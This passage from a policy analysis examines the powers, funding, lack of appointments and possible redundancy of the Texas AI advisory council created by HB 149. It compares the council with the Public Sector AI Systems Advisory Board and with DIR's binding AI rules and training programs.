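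The council could tell the agency about the problem and recommend a fix. It could publish a report on whether state chatbots comply with Texas law and name this one. It could also cover disclosure in its training for agencies or suggest that the legislature clarify the requirement.

The council could not order the agency to add the notice or take the chatbot offline, and it could not write a notice that every agency must use. It also could not fine the agency or demand its records. If the agency ignored the recommendation, the council could only repeat it or publish it.

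The agency itself could fix the chatbot immediately, but it might argue that it does not have to. HB 149 excuses a state agency from a duty to act in any fiscal year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money for that duty. Adding one sentence to a chatbot costs almost nothing, but the exception has no minimum cost. An agency that relied on the exception would have to say so in its next budget request and estimate the cost of complying.

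In theory, the attorney general could intervene. HB 149 would allow a civil investigative demand based on an online complaint from a Texan who had used the chatbot, but not on a report from the council alone. If the attorney general then sent notice of a violation, the agency would have the usual 60 days to fix the problem.

It is less clear whether the attorney general could collect a penalty from a state agency. The penalties apply to a "person," and the disclosure section uses that word for whoever must give the notice, which suggests that it includes agencies. But the penalty would go from one part of the state to another, and the attorney general normally represents state agencies in court, so an informal resolution seems more likely than a lawsuit.

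The legislature has the most direct power over an agency that refuses. It could question the agency's director at a hearing, change the agency's budget or remove the exception for unfunded duties.

The agency would not have to tell the council if it fixed the chatbot, so the council might have to try the chatbot to find out.

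## Money, appointments and the agencies that hold rulemaking power

As of early December 2026, the council appears to have no members, and therefore no chair or staff. Whether it has any money is less clear, but the state's cost estimate for HB 149 included none for the council.

### The cost of HB 149

The Legislative Budget Board issued its final cost estimate for the bill on May 26, 2025, four days before the House accepted the Senate's changes. The board estimated that the bill would cost $24,937,448 over the two fiscal years ending August 31, 2027, and that the state would need 20 new employees, 12 for the attorney general and eight for the Department of Information Resources.

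| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| Attorney general: outside AI experts for investigations and lawsuits | $8.0 million |
| Attorney general: complaint page, case management and other technology | $4.2 million |
| Attorney general: salaries for 12 employees | $2.5 million |
| Attorney general: contractors to manage the technology projects | $0.4 million |
| DIR: computing, audits and support for the sandbox | $6.0 million |
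| DIR: salaries for eight employees | $2.1 million |
| Benefits, equipment and travel for all 20 employees | $1.7 million |
| The council | $0 |

The unrounded amounts for the attorney general and DIR add up to the full total. The board assumed that existing resources could cover the council's administrative costs, and it did not estimate the cost of the council's training programs. The council does not appear in any of the job descriptions for DIR's eight new employees.

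The board's assumption is plausible if the council meets a few times a year in a room provided by DIR, but much less plausible if it hires an executive director, studies the state's AI laws and trains employees across Texas. The board estimated that one program coordinator at DIR would cost $113,278 a year before benefits. The council may also owe DIR money, since the two must sign an agreement that covers "the reimbursement of administrative expenses to the department."

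A fiscal note is only an estimate, and HB 149 appropriates no money. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget includes money for the council, because a small sum could be part of one of DIR's larger budget lines.

DIR has requested about $7.1 million for AI for 2028 and 2029, or roughly $3.6 million a year. GovTech reports that DIR's AI duties in the request include staff support for "appointed AI advisory bodies." The plural suggests that DIR expects to support the council as well as the Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board. GovTech mentions no separate budget line for the council.

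There may not be much left over for it. The Legislative Budget Board had estimated DIR's costs under HB 149 alone at about $4.1 million a year before benefits, which is already more than the annual request. DIR also has to carry out two other AI laws from 2025:

- The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2818* requires DIR to set up an AI division. Texas Policy Research's *HB 2818* gives the budget board's estimate as about $8.1 million over two years, with nine new employees.
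- Senate Bill 1964 (SB 1964) governs the use of AI by public bodies. The Legislative Budget Board estimated that an earlier version would cost about $7.3 million over two years, with 10 new employees.

These figures are not strictly comparable with DIR's request, because DIR may pay for some of the work from other budget lines. But if the sandbox for companies costs about as much as DIR predicted, the council would compete with it for a small amount of money.

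### Does section 9 excuse the council from training?

Section 9 of HB 149 excuses agencies from duties that the legislature has not specifically funded. An agency may still carry out such a duty with other funds, but if it does not, it must certify this to the Legislative Budget Board.

Section 9 covers duties like the council's duty to run training programs, but the council may not be a "state agency" under that section. The Texas Legislature did not define the term for section 9, and elsewhere in HB 149 it distinguished the council from state agencies.

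Section 9 probably covers the council, though no court has ruled on it. The section is about budgets, where "state agency" most naturally means any state body that might receive an appropriation. Excluding the council would also have an odd result, because DIR could stop supporting it in a year without funding, but the council would still have to train state and local employees with no money or support.

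If section 9 applies, the council can skip training in any year without a specific appropriation. Someone would then have to file the certification, which a council with no members cannot do, though DIR might include it in its own request. If section 9 does not apply, the council must still provide training, but this is a light duty.

Section 9 applies more clearly to DIR, which is a state agency. DIR must support the council and create the sandbox for companies, but it could lawfully delay either duty in a year when the legislature had not specifically funded that duty. It would have to say so in its budget request. GovTech's account of the 2028–29 request mentions no such certification, though a news article could easily omit it.

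### No known appointments

In the latest known statement on the council's membership, DIR director Tony Sauerhoff said in the summer of 2026 that appointments were pending. No announcement appears to have followed by early December. An official could have appointed someone without publicity, so some of the seven seats may be filled.

Almost everything else depends on the appointments. Without members the council cannot meet, hire staff, issue a report or sign its agreement with DIR.

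The delay is longer than that of the 2023 advisory council, to which the governor made his first appointments about eight months after its law took effect. The present council's law had been in force for eleven months by the start of December 2026. Governor Abbott filled other technology bodies in the meantime. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025) is dated November 6, 2025, about nine weeks after that board's law took effect. He then named five people to a committee on quantum technology, also created by the 2025 legislature, according to the office's *Governor Abbott Appoints Five To Quantum Initiative Advisory Committee* (2026), dated June 1.

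One possible reason is the number of seats to fill. The legislature created 54 state bodies in 2025, according to *New, Renamed, and Abolished State Governmental Entities* (2025), a guide from the Texas Legislative Council, the legislature's research agency. Some had deadlines. For example, the same three officials appoint the seven members of the Texas Commission on Marriage and Family, in the same proportions as the council's. The commission's report was due on November 1, 2026, and the commission expires at the end of that year. An official with limited time would sensibly fill that commission first. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the fact that the council has no deadline.

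The empty seats will matter most when the legislature meets in January 2027. SB 1964 required DIR to report to lawmakers on its public-sector sandbox, and the attorney general to report on complaints about AI, by November 30, 2026. Without members, the council has no report to submit. Lawmakers could fund the council, set a date for its first appointments or abolish it during the session.

### The Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board

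The board that Abbott filled in November 2025 is separate from the council. SB 1964, which took effect on September 1, 2025, created the board, while HB 149 created the council. The two are easy to confuse because both are new AI bodies from the same legislative session, and DIR must provide administrative support to both. The Texas Legislative Council lists each under its own law.

Under SB 1964, the governor or the governor's designee appoints all eight board members to two-year terms without pay. Six must represent state agencies, and two must be members of the public with expertise in technology. Governor Greg Abbott chose the chief information officers of the Workforce Commission, the Health and Human Services Commission, the transportation department and the attorney general's office. He also chose the prison system's chief financial officer and the head of the Office of Public Insurance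 Counsel. The two public members work for the consulting firm CGI and the data company Snowflake.

The board helps state agencies use AI. It shares information among them, advises DIR, and looks for ways AI could reduce agencies' administrative work. It can also recommend eliminating rules that restrict AI innovation. Like the council, it cannot make rules.

Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, wrongly reported that the board was part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act and would regulate state agencies' use of AI. It also described the members as coming from the public, although six of the eight are state officials. StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* (2025) correctly calls the board "advisory" in its headline, but its opening sentence calls it an "oversight board," which suggests more power than the board has.

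| | The council | Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its AI role | HB 149 | SB 1964 | SB 1964, HB 149 and other laws |
| Who appoints the members | Governor, lieutenant governor and speaker | Governor or designee | Not applicable |
| Members in December 2026 | None known | Eight appointed in November 2025 | Not applicable |
| Main subject | AI anywhere in Texas | AI in state agencies | AI in state and local government, and both sandboxes |
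| Can it bind state agencies? | No | No | Yes, by rule |

### DIR's binding rules

DIR can write AI rules that state agencies have to follow, a power that comes mainly from SB 1964. The Senate Research Center's analysis of HB 149 points to an express grant of rulemaking power to DIR, but the section it cites concerns only the application form for the sandbox.

SB 1964 requires DIR to make two sets of rules. The first is a code of ethics for public bodies that buy, build or use AI, covering subjects such as human oversight, fairness and privacy. The second establishes minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, meaning those intended to make or control decisions that significantly affect people's access to government services. A system that decides by itself who gets unemployment benefits would qualify. An agency must assess and document such a system's security risks, performance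 and transparency before deploying it and after any material change to it.

GovTech reported that DIR's board adopted both sets of rules in February 2026 and that DIR expected state agencies to adopt AI ethics policies by August. SB 1964 requires state agencies and local governments to adopt DIR's code and standards, and state agencies must report on their compliance in a regular technology review. An agency that learns of a violation must report it to the attorney general, who can ask a court to stop it. A vendor that ignores two notices of a violation can lose its contract. If a vendor loses more than one contract this way, the state comptroller can bar it from state work.

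DIR has also written the kind of standard notice that the council could only suggest. Its template, AI System Facts, is for public-facing AI systems and for systems that play a controlling role in important decisions about people. According to GovTech, Sauerhoff told DIR's board that the notice satisfies both HB 149 and SB 1964. A state agency whose chatbot does not disclose that it is an AI can therefore use this form instead of waiting for the council's advice.

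DIR's code of ethics and minimum standards apply to government. A private company might have to meet them when it sells AI to a state agency, but they do not cover a private employer's hiring software or a landlord's tenant-screening system.

### Training that DIR already provides

DIR is already responsible for most of the training that is the council's one clear duty. DIR must certify at least five programs for the annual AI training required of certain public employees, in consultation with the Public Sector AI Systems Advisory Board. By early May 2026, DIR had received 87 applications, certified 57 programs and declined 21, and by the summer it had certified more than 100.

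DIR also published its own free course on April 7, which had more than 60,000 views on YouTube by the summer. SB 1964 separately requires DIR to produce training materials for public employees and hold statewide forums and training sessions on good practice. The council's training is for the same state and local bodies.

The council could still teach something different, such as how HB 149 applies to a city's chatbot. But its course would presumably need DIR's certification to count toward the annual requirement. DIR certifies courses on how employees can use AI in their jobs, so a purely legal course might not qualify.

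### Is the council redundant?

The council's best-known critics, Dean Ball and Texas Policy Research, worried that it would be too powerful. The argument that it is redundant rests on comparing HB 149 with SB 1964. The legislature gave final approval to both bills on May 30, 2025. The bills assign two new bodies to look for ways that state agencies could use AI and for rules that hold AI back, and they make both DIR and the council responsible for providing training. DIR and the board are much better placed to do the work inside state government because they have staff, members and direct access to agencies.

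There is still an argument for an outside body that only advises. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for the 2023 council in *TPPF Commends Governor Greg Abbott Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and Speaker Dade*, saying that state agencies had used AI for years to make decisions affecting taxpayers without transparency. That complaint still has some force because SB 1964 makes agencies' impact assessments of heightened-scrutiny systems confidential, and six of the eight people on the board represent agencies that might use such systems. A council of outsiders would have less reason to protect those agencies, but it could not demand the assessments and would depend on what agencies chose to share.

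The case for the council is stronger on subjects outside government. Neither the board's duties nor DIR's AI rules cover whether Texas product liability law works for chatbots, or whether technology companies use AI to censor their competitors. The attorney general can sue companies under existing law, but SB 1964 does not give that office a comparable assignment to recommend changes to product liability law. An advisory council can study these questions without imposing costs on companies, which answers much of Ball's objection to the earlier draft.

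If the three officials appoint members, the council would probably do best to leave most training to DIR and start with the study of AI regulation. That study can cover private companies, and the council could publish it without anyone's approval, though it would still need someone to write it.
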